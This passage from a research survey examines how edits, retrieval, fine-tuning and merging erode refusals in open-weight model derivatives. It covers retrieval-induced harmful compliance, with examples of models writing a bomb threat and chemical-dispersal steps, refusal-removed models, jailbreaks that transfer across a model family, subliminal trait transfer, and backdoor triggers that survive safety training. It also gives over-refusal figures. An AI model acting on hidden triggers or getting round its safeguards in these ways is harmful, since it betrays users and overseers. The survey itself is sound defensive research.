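Both safety scores rose again between 50 and 100 edits, but the model's MMLU score shows that it had not recovered. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise reflects severe disruption of the model's knowledge. On ToxiGen, broken models often scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67%. These add up to 100%, as you would expect if each model gave every statement the same label.

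The MEMIT results are better evidence that editing can make a model less safe while it still works. After 100 edits, Llama-2-7B-Chat still scored 44.9% on MMLU, almost the same as before, but its TruthfulQA score had fallen from 30.2% to 24.7%. With MEND, the TruthfulQA and ToxiGen scores barely changed over 1,000 edits. Neither test measures refusals, and the original model's ToxiGen score was already close to chance, so these results are weak evidence of whether an edited model would help with a harmful request.

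Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, tested how editing a model affects its answers to harmful requests. They made a single ROME edit to Llama-2-7B-Chat on a sensitive topic, such as hate speech or fake news, and had GPT-4 judge the model's answers to other questions. Across six such topics, the share of unethical answers rose by 8 to 48 percentage points for questions on the same topic as the edit. For questions on other topics, the change ranged from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 5.

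However, the inserted answers were themselves unethical, so the study doesn't show what happens when a volunteer updates the name of a health minister. Its most useful result for maintainers is that the damage from one edit spread little to other topics. The study didn't test whether the damage would spread further after thousands of edits.

Ordinary edits might eventually affect refusals, because each edit shifts the activations for any request whose keys overlap with those of the edited fact, and refusals depend on those activations. One small shift would probably make no difference, but the shifts add up. Editing half a million facts in batches of 100 takes 5,000 updates. If these were all the same size and at right angles to one another, together they would move the weights about 71 times (√5,000) as far as one update. Whether that is far enough to weaken refusals depends on the direction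 of the movement, which general ability scores don't measure.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) comes closest to the test a maintainer would need. It makes up to 10,000 edits to each of four models and, after every 1,000, runs XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous. It also tests reading comprehension and common sense at the same points, which helps distinguish a loss of refusals from a general loss of ability. Maintainers who copy this design should score the two kinds of request separately, because better results on the harmless requests could hide a drop in refusals of unsafe ones in a combined score.

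### Deliberately harmful edits

The same methods can also insert falsehoods. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested edits meant to introduce misinformation, bias or unsafe behaviour. In its tests, such edits could reliably lead models to wrong or unsafe conclusions while leaving their general abilities largely intact, which makes the edits hard to detect.

The less visible damage may offer a way to catch them. In one set of results, ROME and MEMIT scored only 37% to 50% on locality, which measures how well an edit preserves a model's answers to unrelated questions. Someone with the original model could ask it and the derivative the same questions and look for unexpected differences. But in a community that edits facts all the time, many of those differences would come from legitimate updates, so a reviewer would need a record of the intended changes to tell which differences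 were legitimate.

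## Is it safer to supply new facts by retrieval?

Retrieval is easier to undo than a change to the weights, but it can still make a model less safe. In several experiments, models answered harmful requests more often when the prompt contained relevant documents, even harmless ones. The effect was large in some models and almost absent in others.

### The case for leaving the weights alone

A maintainer who relies on retrieval keeps running the original model, M0, however many facts change. In July 2025, for example, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321, and abolished all 696 districts, which removed the district from every postal address. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested language models for knowledge of the reform. Of the 26 open-weight models they ran themselves, only Muse-Glimmer-30B had it.

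To update the other 25 models by knowledge editing, someone would have to write thousands of related facts into each one. With retrieval, a volunteer can add the official conversion table to a document collection once, and every model can use it. If an entry is wrong, the volunteer can correct it without retraining any of the models.

Retrieval also improves answers. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), Yu, Stroebl and colleagues asked a small Llama 3.2 model questions that Wikipedia could answer. Its average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5 when it could search Wikipedia.

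Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it changes the prompt, and the model's answer depends on both. A model that refuses a harmful question asked alone may not refuse it when it follows five paragraphs of text.

### Harmful answers with safe documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the retrieval condition, they gave the model the five English Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to each question and told it to use only those. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe.

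Eight of the eleven models became much less safe with retrieval. The share of questions that Llama-3-8B answered unsafely rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and its unsafe answers spread from 7 of the 16 risk categories to all 16.

The researchers also checked the documents and counted each set of five as unsafe if at least one contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from seven of the models.

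| Model | No retrieval | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

An and colleagues also report that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe documents. This figure is easy to misread, because it depends on how common safe documents were. They made up 94.7% of the sets, or about 5,296 of the 5,592 questions, which leaves 296 questions with unsafe documents:

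safe documents: 5,296 × 0.079 ≈ 418 unsafe answers

unsafe documents: 296 × 0.315 ≈ 93 unsafe answers

share with safe documents: 418 / (418 + 93) ≈ 81.8%

If half of the sets had been unsafe, the same model would have given about 221 unsafe answers with safe documents and 881 with unsafe ones. Safe documents would then have accounted for 20% of the unsafe answers, even though the model responded to each kind of document as before. The rise from 0.3% to 7.9% is better evidence that safe documents weaken refusals. The 7.9% may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted a document as unsafe only when two models agreed, so some harmful ones probably passed as safe.

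Gemma's low figures are misleading for a different reason. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers, so it was probably failing at the task rather than recognizing harm.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the documents supplied were safe. Sometimes the model used harmless information harmfully, such as by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own knowledge, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that summarizing documents is too unlike the examples in safety training to trigger a refusal, but they did not test this. They found that a single document could change a model's behaviour and that adding more documents tended to make it less safe.

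### Does the topic matter, or only the answer?

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated several possible causes. They used 346 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer, and chose the documents themselves instead of relying on a search program. Each model answered every question under four conditions:

- With no documents, which gives a baseline.
- With an article containing the answer, which tests whether the model still refuses when the information is in the prompt.
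- With articles on the same topic that don't contain the answer, which tests whether the topic alone weakens refusals.
- With articles on unrelated, harmless subjects, which tests the effect of extra text.

The researchers counted a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it harmful. All five models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the prompt and the fewest with unrelated articles, so extra text alone doesn't explain the loss of safety. However, the low rate with unrelated articles is partly misleading, since models often declined only because the documents lacked the information.

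When given the same-topic articles, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B gave harmful responses about as often as with no documents, or less often. Phi-4-14B gave them slightly more often, and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more often. These results support An and colleagues' finding for Qwen but not for most of the other models.

The researchers also measured how often responses contained the specific harmful information in a reference answer. These percentages differ from attack success rates because a response can be harmful without containing that information.

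| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different test questions. An and colleagues included specialized advice and requests to write harmful content. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out both, and they also checked that the same-topic articles did not answer the question, a stricter test than whether a document seems safe.

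When the answer comes from a Wikipedia article, the user could have read the article instead. Qwen's behaviour is more worrying when the articles cover the same topic but don't contain the answer, because the harmful information then comes from the weights. In one example, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given articles on the topic, it responded that they did not contain the answer and then gave its own instructions.

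### Warnings that weaken refusals

Retrieving a relevant web page can make a model more compliant with a harmful request, even when the page opposes the harmful behaviour. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open-weight models 320 harmful requests and real web pages to fetch. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with irrelevant pages, 2.25 with a relevant page that opposed the harmful behaviour, and 2.91 with one that directly supported it.

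A page about emergency procedures for fire wardens led a Qwen model to write a detailed bomb threat that it refused to write without the page. The harmful details in such responses were often missing from the pages. When the researchers hid the words related to the topic, the models refused again. These results support the idea that a relevant page can prompt a model to use harmful knowledge it already has.

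Four of the eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which raises the average. With pages opposing the harmful behaviour, the mean score rose by 0.70 for the Qwen models and by 0.20 for the other four. Three models also appear in RAG-Safety-Bench, with similar results. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.76 to 1.93 and Gemma-3-12B's fell from 2.02 to 1.97. The Llama result is less certain because nearly half of the model's responses contained only a command to fetch the page.

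The timing of the search also affects the score. The average across all pages was 2.66 when a model fetched the page and answered the harmful request in the same turn, and 2.44 when it fetched the page one turn before receiving the request. Separating the two steps removed about a quarter of the rise above 1.80, and a maintainer can do this without changing the weights.

### Models that decide when to search

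Yu and colleagues studied agents, which are models that can choose to search and write their own queries. They compared ordinary models, agents built on them, and "uncensored" versions from which other people had removed the refusal direction. The table shows the percentage of SafeArena's harmful requests that each one refused.

| Model | Ordinary | Wikipedia agent | Web agent | Web agent with safety reminders | Uncensored, no search |
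|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 65 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 79 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 79 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 86 | 57 | 57 | 55 | 46 |

Access to search alone removed most of the difference between Llama's ordinary and uncensored versions. Yu and colleagues say that agents often behave less safely than uncensored models, but for refusals this is true mainly on their tests of social bias. On both sets of harmful requests, the uncensored versions refused least. Safety reminders in the prompt nearly restored Llama's refusals but did not help Qwen or Mistral.

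The researchers conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of what the model retrieves. In their tests, a single document caused most of the loss, and a search method that found about three times as many of the right documents barely changed the results. However, they measured search quality on a separate fact-checking dataset and did not compare relevant documents with irrelevant ones. The two studies that made this comparison found that relevance matters a great deal.

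### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Retrieval keeps a frozen model up to date only if the model uses the new document over the old fact in its weights. Earlier results seemed to conflict on whether models do this. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models ignored contradicting passages about 47% of the time, whereas Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models accepted them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the quality of the text explains the difference. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in existing passages, which could leave the rest of the text inconsistent with the new name, while Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written for the purpose.

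Jeripity Venkata then tested five models on 450 factual questions, each accompanied by one sentence that gave a false answer. Of the two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer for 94.7% of obscure facts and 72.0% of well-known ones, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 97.3% and 94.0%.

Both models resisted the false answer more if they had already answered from memory in the conversation. In that case, Llama adopted the false answer for 84.6% of obscure facts and 53.8% of well-known ones, and DeepSeek did so for 64.4% and 43.4%, respectively. If true updates work the same way, the hardest facts to replace would be well-known ones that the model has already stated in the conversation.

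Instructions had the largest effect. When told to rely only on the document, all five models followed the document every time. When told to use their own knowledge instead, the three closed models followed the document in 6–12% of cases, but Llama followed it in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. A maintainer can therefore get an open-weight model to use new facts from a document fairly easily, but it will probably use false ones too.

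Whether a model relies on a document or its memory seems to have a fairly simple internal basis. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in the model's activations that shifts it towards one or the other. They identified the direction using simple factual conflicts, and it also worked on retrieval tasks. Controlling individual parts of the network may be less reliable. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which components that pushed the model towards memory or context could swap roles when the conflict changed slightly.

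### A document collection after ten years

A collection that many people maintain for years will contain documents that were once correct but are now outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform rules. Adding one genuine but outdated document overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had got right on its own, and 37% for a Qwen model. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction that helps a frozen model accept new facts therefore also makes outdated documents more harmful.

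Adding dates helped only a little. In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was either still valid or out of date. The models mostly failed to adjust their answers. When the prompt included the date the old guidance stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models, which volunteers are more likely to run, improved less.

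A frozen model would probably do worse, because it won't already know the current answer. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier findings that when documents disagree, models prefer the one that matches their memory. For a frozen model, that will often be the outdated one. In Phan and Nguyen's tests, small models that did not know about the Vietnamese reform gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time when given both old and new passages. Five models that knew about it did so 0–5% of the time, though they also differed in size or developer. *HoH* (2025), another test of retrieval with outdated passages, found that retrieving only outdated information can be worse than retrieving nothing relevant.

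Putting today's date in the prompt helps most when the model already has the new fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied cases in which a model's weights held both an old and a newer fact but the model favoured the old one. Adding a date recovered the newer fact in 61–81% of these cases. A date can't supply facts from after a frozen model's training.

It is better to record when each document stopped applying than to delete outdated ones, because some users still need them, such as a lawyer working on a 2024 contract. Ahmed and colleagues also tested a search method that favours recent documents. It reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, helped little when they were missing, and could favour outdated documents when they were wrong. The collection therefore needs careful records, which volunteers have often failed to keep for the models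 themselves.

Harmful documents may also build up. If the share of questions that retrieve an unsafe document rose from 5.3% to 20%, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers would rise from 9.2% to 12.6%, based on the rates in An and colleagues' study. Attackers can also plant harmful documents, and retrieval can restore dangerous knowledge that a developer left out of training.

An and colleagues suggest adapting safety training to retrieval. The developer of a frozen model won't do this, so volunteers would have to, and they would be changing the model's weights, which using retrieval was supposed to avoid.

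### What maintainers can undo and what they can see

Retrieval's main advantage is that a maintainer can reverse it completely. Deleting a document removes its influence on later answers, and turning retrieval off restores M0's original behaviour. Merged fine-tunes and knowledge edits are harder to undo without the original file. Retrieval also doesn't damage the weights as documents accumulate, so even the ten-thousandth document has no effect on a question that doesn't retrieve it.

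The documents are also easier to inspect than weights. A maintainer can read them, search them for a false claim and record which ones the model received before each answer. But inspecting the documents won't reveal harmful information that comes from the model itself. Automated screening can also miss harmful documents. When Nawal and colleagues used a safety classifier to screen web pages, it flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly supported the harmful behaviour, while also flagging 18.8% of the pages that opposed it.

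Filtering the model's answers worked better, leaving 5.1% of responses harmful with retrieval and 3.6% without, but the filter had a false-positive rate of 21–25%. Someone running the model at home could also leave the filter out, as with Stable Diffusion's filter. A safety test of M0 alone doesn't show how it will behave with retrieval, so maintainers also need to test the model together with its documents and instructions, and repeat the test as the collection changes.

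For a maintainer who only needs current facts, retrieval is the safer choice if the model still refuses harmful requests in such a test. New languages and skills will probably still require fine-tuning. These experiments did not test retrieval after a series of harmless fine-tunes, so it is unknown whether the safety losses from retrieval and fine-tuning would add up. In An and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B v0.3 was already fairly unsafe and became less safe with retrieval, even when the retrieved documents were safe.

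## How safe are the edited models people publish, and what do they inherit?

Some published derivatives are much less safe than the models they came from, some are about as safe, and a few are safer. Their model cards do little to show which are which, and the available safety tests often disagree. Derivatives can also inherit weaknesses that refusal tests won't detect.

### What makers write about safety

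In January 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter* collected the public records of 2,688 derivatives of four small models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1B and a 1.5-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1. It selected the model cards that mentioned fine-tuning or safety and used a language model to check what each one covered. About 40% of the derivatives had a card that described the task, and about as many had one that described the training method. Only 13% had a card that named the training data, and only 147 (5%) had one with any information about safety. All four topics were covered in 65 cards.

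The 5% figure is generous because it includes cards announcing that the maker had removed the model's refusals, but the keyword search may also have missed some cards that discuss safety in other words. Makers documented larger models slightly better, with safety information for 324 of the 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B (10%).

### Measured losses in two small families

The same researchers tested seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. They compared each with the developer's safety-trained version, and also tested Meta's Llama base model from before safety training. The safety score is 100 minus the average attack success rate on five sets of harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama scored 55.8 and the original Qwen 64.0. These two models answered 27.4% and 46.4%, respectively, of harmless requests that sound risky. The table shows how many points each derivative gained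 or lost.

| Model | Purpose or training | Safety score | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base model | Before safety training | −17.5 | +3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Operating other programs | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
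| Abliterated | Refusals deliberately removed | −1.9 | −2.0 |
| APIGen-FC | Operating other programs | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful (Qwen) | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Operating other programs | +18.5 | −29.7 |

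The six ordinary fine-tunes of Llama lost 3.3 points on average, more than the version whose maker had removed its refusals. But Aegis accounts for most of that loss, and it may never have had Meta's safety training. The researchers measured how far the weights in a middle layer of each model were from those of the safety-trained Llama. The base model, Aegis and code-instruct were all exactly the same distance away, 18.3%, while the other derivatives were at most 3.8% away. This suggests that the makers of Aegis and code-instruct started from the base model. The other four ordinary fine-tunes lost only 0.6 points on average, so the choice of starting file may have mattered more than the fine-tuning.

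Removing the refusals lowered the score by only 1.9 points, which is surprising. The test gave every model a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which could have hidden some of the damage. The original model also already fulfilled about 44% of the harmful requests, so its score had less room to fall than a safer model's.

In the Qwen family, results for the three models not trained on harmful data range from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 18.5. The model that gained 18.5 points also answered far fewer harmless requests, which makes the gain less impressive. It may have become less willing or less able to answer requests of any kind.

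The researchers chose well-documented models with varied uses, so these averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole. They also tested four derivatives of each of two larger models. The Llama-3.1-8B derivatives were on average 1.4 points safer than the original, and the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives were 2.3 points less safe, although the makers of two of the four in each group had removed refusals or trained on harmful data.

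### Twelve versions of OLMo 3

A developer's own releases can differ just as widely. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* covers twelve versions of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3. The Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 3.9% for the Instruct version.

The developer trained five experimental versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Their unsafe rates varied widely with what it rewarded: 10.3% for following instructions, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general conversation. The general conversation version was less safe than the base model, which had an unsafe rate of 39.0%. The versions also used different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the data.

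Safety can change without any edit to the weights. Users of Qwen3 can turn its written reasoning on or off. Turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7-billion-weight model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8-billion-weight one. Someone who tests a derivative with reasoning off and then runs it with reasoning on could therefore underestimate the risk.

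### Models made to have no refusals

Makers have deliberately removed refusals from thousands of derivatives. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 Hugging Face repositories connected with removing safeguards. The researchers searched with English, Chinese and Japanese keywords, collected everything published by 15 prolific makers, and used a language model to sort the results. The repositories comprise 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets, so there are far fewer distinct models than repositories. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such a model.

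*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reported an earlier count of 11,598 unrestricted models among more than 700,000, or under 2%. They averaged 15,461 downloads, and Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them under its content policy. The most downloaded was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with 20 million downloads. It is the developer's original base model and had no refusals to remove. The two counts use different definitions and methods, so they don't show how fast the number is growing.

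A maintainer who has no interest in removing refusals can still use one of these models, for example by merging it with others because it writes well.

### Refusal and harm are different measurements

Many safety tests look for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that". Others use a second model to classify the answer as harmful or safe. Lee and colleagues applied both kinds of test to 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and the two disagreed on 9,653 (about a tenth). In 92% of those cases, the answer contained no refusal phrase but the safety classifier Llama Guard rated it safe.

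A safe answer doesn't have to contain a refusal. It might explain why something is dangerous without saying how to do it. In one set of 1,800 answers from models fine-tuned on harmful examples with some layers frozen, 535 contained no refusal but were judged safe. Two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Counting only refusals would treat all 535 as failures.

Fine-tuning can also break a model in ways that distort safety test results. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and gave them 1,840 unsafe prompts. For four of the datasets, they could measure how well the models learned the task and picked the most accurate version, as a practitioner probably would.

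Two of those datasets, ARC and BoolQ, have one-word or one-letter answers. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Llama Guard rated 48.7% of Qwen3-4B's answers harmful, up from 27.0%. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. But the researchers read the output of models trained on these datasets and found that some answered safety prompts with a single letter or word. Llama Guard had often rated these meaningless answers harmful, so the apparent loss of safety may largely be a loss of ability.

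Suppose someone asks such a model for a phishing email and it replies "B". Three measures could give three different results:

- A check for refusal wording counts the reply as a failure, because the model did not refuse.
- A person looking for usable harmful content counts it as safe.
- A coherence check rejects it as broken.

A maintainer who relied only on the person's judgment could conclude that a useless model was perfectly safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's answers alongside safety results to help catch such cases.

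Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are more reassuring than most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. Llama Guard rated 5.1% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 3.6% to 7.8% for the versions fine-tuned on the four tasks. Longer training may explain part of the difference from the earlier experiments. Across the experiments, safety generally fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered, though the researchers could not explain why. Measuring harm instead of refusal probably lowered the figures too.

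The choice of test questions can change whether an edited model appears safer or less safe than the original. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B gave fewer harmful answers than before on SORRY-Bench but more on a set of clearly malicious requests from another collection.

### When judges disagree

The losses in the Llama and Qwen families are less certain than they appear in the table. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. On 275,966 answers collected after the researchers applied their repair, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time, less than the 25% expected if each had picked one of two labels at random. Agreement was higher on multiple-choice questions, so it was probably below 22.4% on harmful requests.

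Some majority labels also look wrong. One of Vikhr's answers began "I'm sorry but I cannot assist", yet the judges counted it as harmful compliance, which the rest of the answer may or may not justify. Differences of two or three points between derivatives therefore mean very little. The 14-point losses are more likely to be real, though their exact size is uncertain.

A derivative that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with two judges and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Airavata, a Hindi model descended from Llama 2, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and complied with 11.7% of harmful ones, compared with 0.8% and 0.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two judges agreed more about over-refusal than about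 harm.

### Jailbreaks that work on a whole family

A derivative can inherit weaknesses from the original model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, searched automatically for jailbreak prompts that worked on several released models, then tried the prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. The prompts worked best on descendants of the model the researchers found them on, and significantly less well on descendants of other models.

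A simple classifier could use an original model's activations to predict which jailbreaks would carry over to models fine-tuned from it. The classifier needed no information from the fine-tuned models, which suggests that the shared weakness existed before fine-tuning.

An attacker who knows which public model a company's private derivative came from can therefore prepare prompts in advance, without access to the derivative. The risk would grow if open releases stopped, because attackers could spend years studying the same few originals, and every new derivative would still share their weaknesses. However, the derivatives in these experiments were one fine-tune away from the original, so the results don't show how well a jailbreak survives ten or twenty edits.

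### Traits hidden in training data

Models can also pass on traits through training data that looks harmless, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They told a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything except the numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on what remained. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before the fine-tuning. Training on numbers from a misaligned model similarly made a copy give some misaligned answers.

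The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different bases. A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows why the base matters. Let the teacher's weights be θ0 + Δ, where θ0 is the shared base and Δ is a small change that includes the trait. Let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ. If the student starts at θ0 and takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

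step = η JᵀJΔ

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore doesn't move away from the teacher overall, whatever the training data is about.

Suppose a model has two weights, the second of which controls the trait, and the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by Δ = (1, 2). If both weights affect the number sequences equally, J = (1, 1) and JΔ = 3. With η = 0.1, the student's step is 0.1 × 3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3). The trait weight has moved towards the teacher's value even though the student trained only on numbers. If the student has a different base, its weights are not linked to the teacher's in this way.

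This matters to maintainers because they often use one model to write training examples for another. If both descend from the same frozen model, the examples could carry a fault that no filter on their content would catch. The risk is hard to estimate because the effect may be fragile. Schrodi and colleagues reported in 2025 that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

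### Hidden triggers and later training

A trigger planted in a model can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. The behaviour persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to expose it, and was most persistent in the largest models.

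Ordinary fine-tuning by third parties may not remove triggers either. In 2020, Kurita and colleagues planted triggers in BERT, an early language model, and found that they could survive later fine-tuning for text classification.

But some triggers are easier to remove. In 2024, Price and colleagues reported on models that misbehaved when they were given news from after their training cutoff. Standard safety training largely removed this behaviour, at least in the modest-sized models they tested. This trigger is especially relevant to frozen models, because retrieval will give them more of this news as they age. A model with the trigger could behave normally when released and misbehave more often every year, with no further change to its weights.

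### Merging in someone else's faults

Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that popular merging methods could pass on one parent's lack of safety along with its skills.

A merged model inherits more of an unsafe parent's change when the merge strength, λ, is higher. The task-arithmetic formula introduced earlier multiplies each parent's change by λ/n, where n is the number of parents. With four parents and λ = 1, an unsafe parent contributes a quarter of its change, which might be too little to affect refusals. With λ = 4, it contributes all of it. A maintainer who raises λ to strengthen a language skill would also scale up the unsafe parent's change by the same factor.

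Arora and colleagues reported in 2024 that merging could also weaken a hidden trigger in one model by averaging that model with others. This depends on whether the other models share the trigger, which they might if they all descend from the same widely used model.

### Do flaws outlast safety training?

Some flaws may last longer than refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning examples work against refusals, but they almost never contain a hidden trigger, so the training doesn't teach the model to stop responding to it. The weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit also seem to depend on features that ordinary fine-tuning leaves mostly unchanged.

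The evidence for this is indirect. The jailbreak experiments followed models through a single fine-tune. Hubinger and colleagues planted their triggers deliberately and designed some of them to be hard to remove, so accidental faults may be less durable. None of these studies measured both refusals and an inherited flaw over a long series of harmless edits. A direct test would start with a safety-trained model that contains a known trigger, fine-tune it repeatedly on ordinary data, and check after each edit whether it still refuses harmful requests and still responds to the trigger.

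### Tracing affected models

When someone finds a fault in a model, the people using its descendants need to know. But when makers on Hugging Face report which model theirs was built from, nobody checks. Indirect descendants are common enough to matter, since 7% of model downloads go to models at least two rounds of changes away from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

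Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover missing links from how well each model predicts examples of different tasks. Fine-tuning on a task improves these predictions, and the model's descendants tend to keep the improvement. For each possible parent f of a model m, the method calculates the improvement δ on every task, then scores the pair:

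score = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

The score is highest when m does better than a possible parent on exactly one task and the same on the others, which is the pattern expected between a parent and its child. Suppose someone made m by fine-tuning an original model on mathematics and then on summaries, and someone else trained m further on translation. The table gives invented values of δ for three possible parents of m.

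| Possible parent of m | Mathematics | Summaries | Translation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics model | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Translation model | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The mathematics model scores highest and is the true parent. The method then chooses the family tree with the highest total score. In 25 small trees that the researchers built, it found the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% of the time with similar ones. Assuming that every model came directly from the original model would have been right 32% of the time.

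Real families are harder to reconstruct because the method doesn't cover merges, and it assumes that every intermediate model is available and that the investigator knows all the tasks. For open-weight models, investigators can also compare the weights directly. Ogawa and colleagues did this and recovered every link in their trees, but the comparison didn't show which model in each pair was the parent. In a family descended from a known frozen model, investigators could work that out by following the links outward from it.

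Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, address the narrower problem of whether one particular model descends from another. They check whether the difference between the two models' weights matches the difference in the models' knowledge. The test is also meant to reject false claims, such as a grandparent model presented as the direct parent. They treat a match as necessary for descent, so a mismatch counts strongly against a claim, but a match doesn't prove it.

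A family tree shows which models to test, but not which ones still have the fault, since later edits may have removed it. Testing may require the original weights. Ogawa and colleagues point to a 2026 method that detects hidden triggers by comparing a derivative with its base model, and that works less well when the base model is missing. Maintainers therefore have a practical reason to keep the original file even after everyone has moved to newer derivatives.

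## Can maintainers preserve or repair the safety training?

Maintainers can keep most of a model's refusals through several edits and restore some that earlier edits removed. But the strongest protection often increases refusals of harmless requests too, and researchers have tested these methods on at most five edits in a row. Several methods also need a copy of the original model.

### Replaying safety examples

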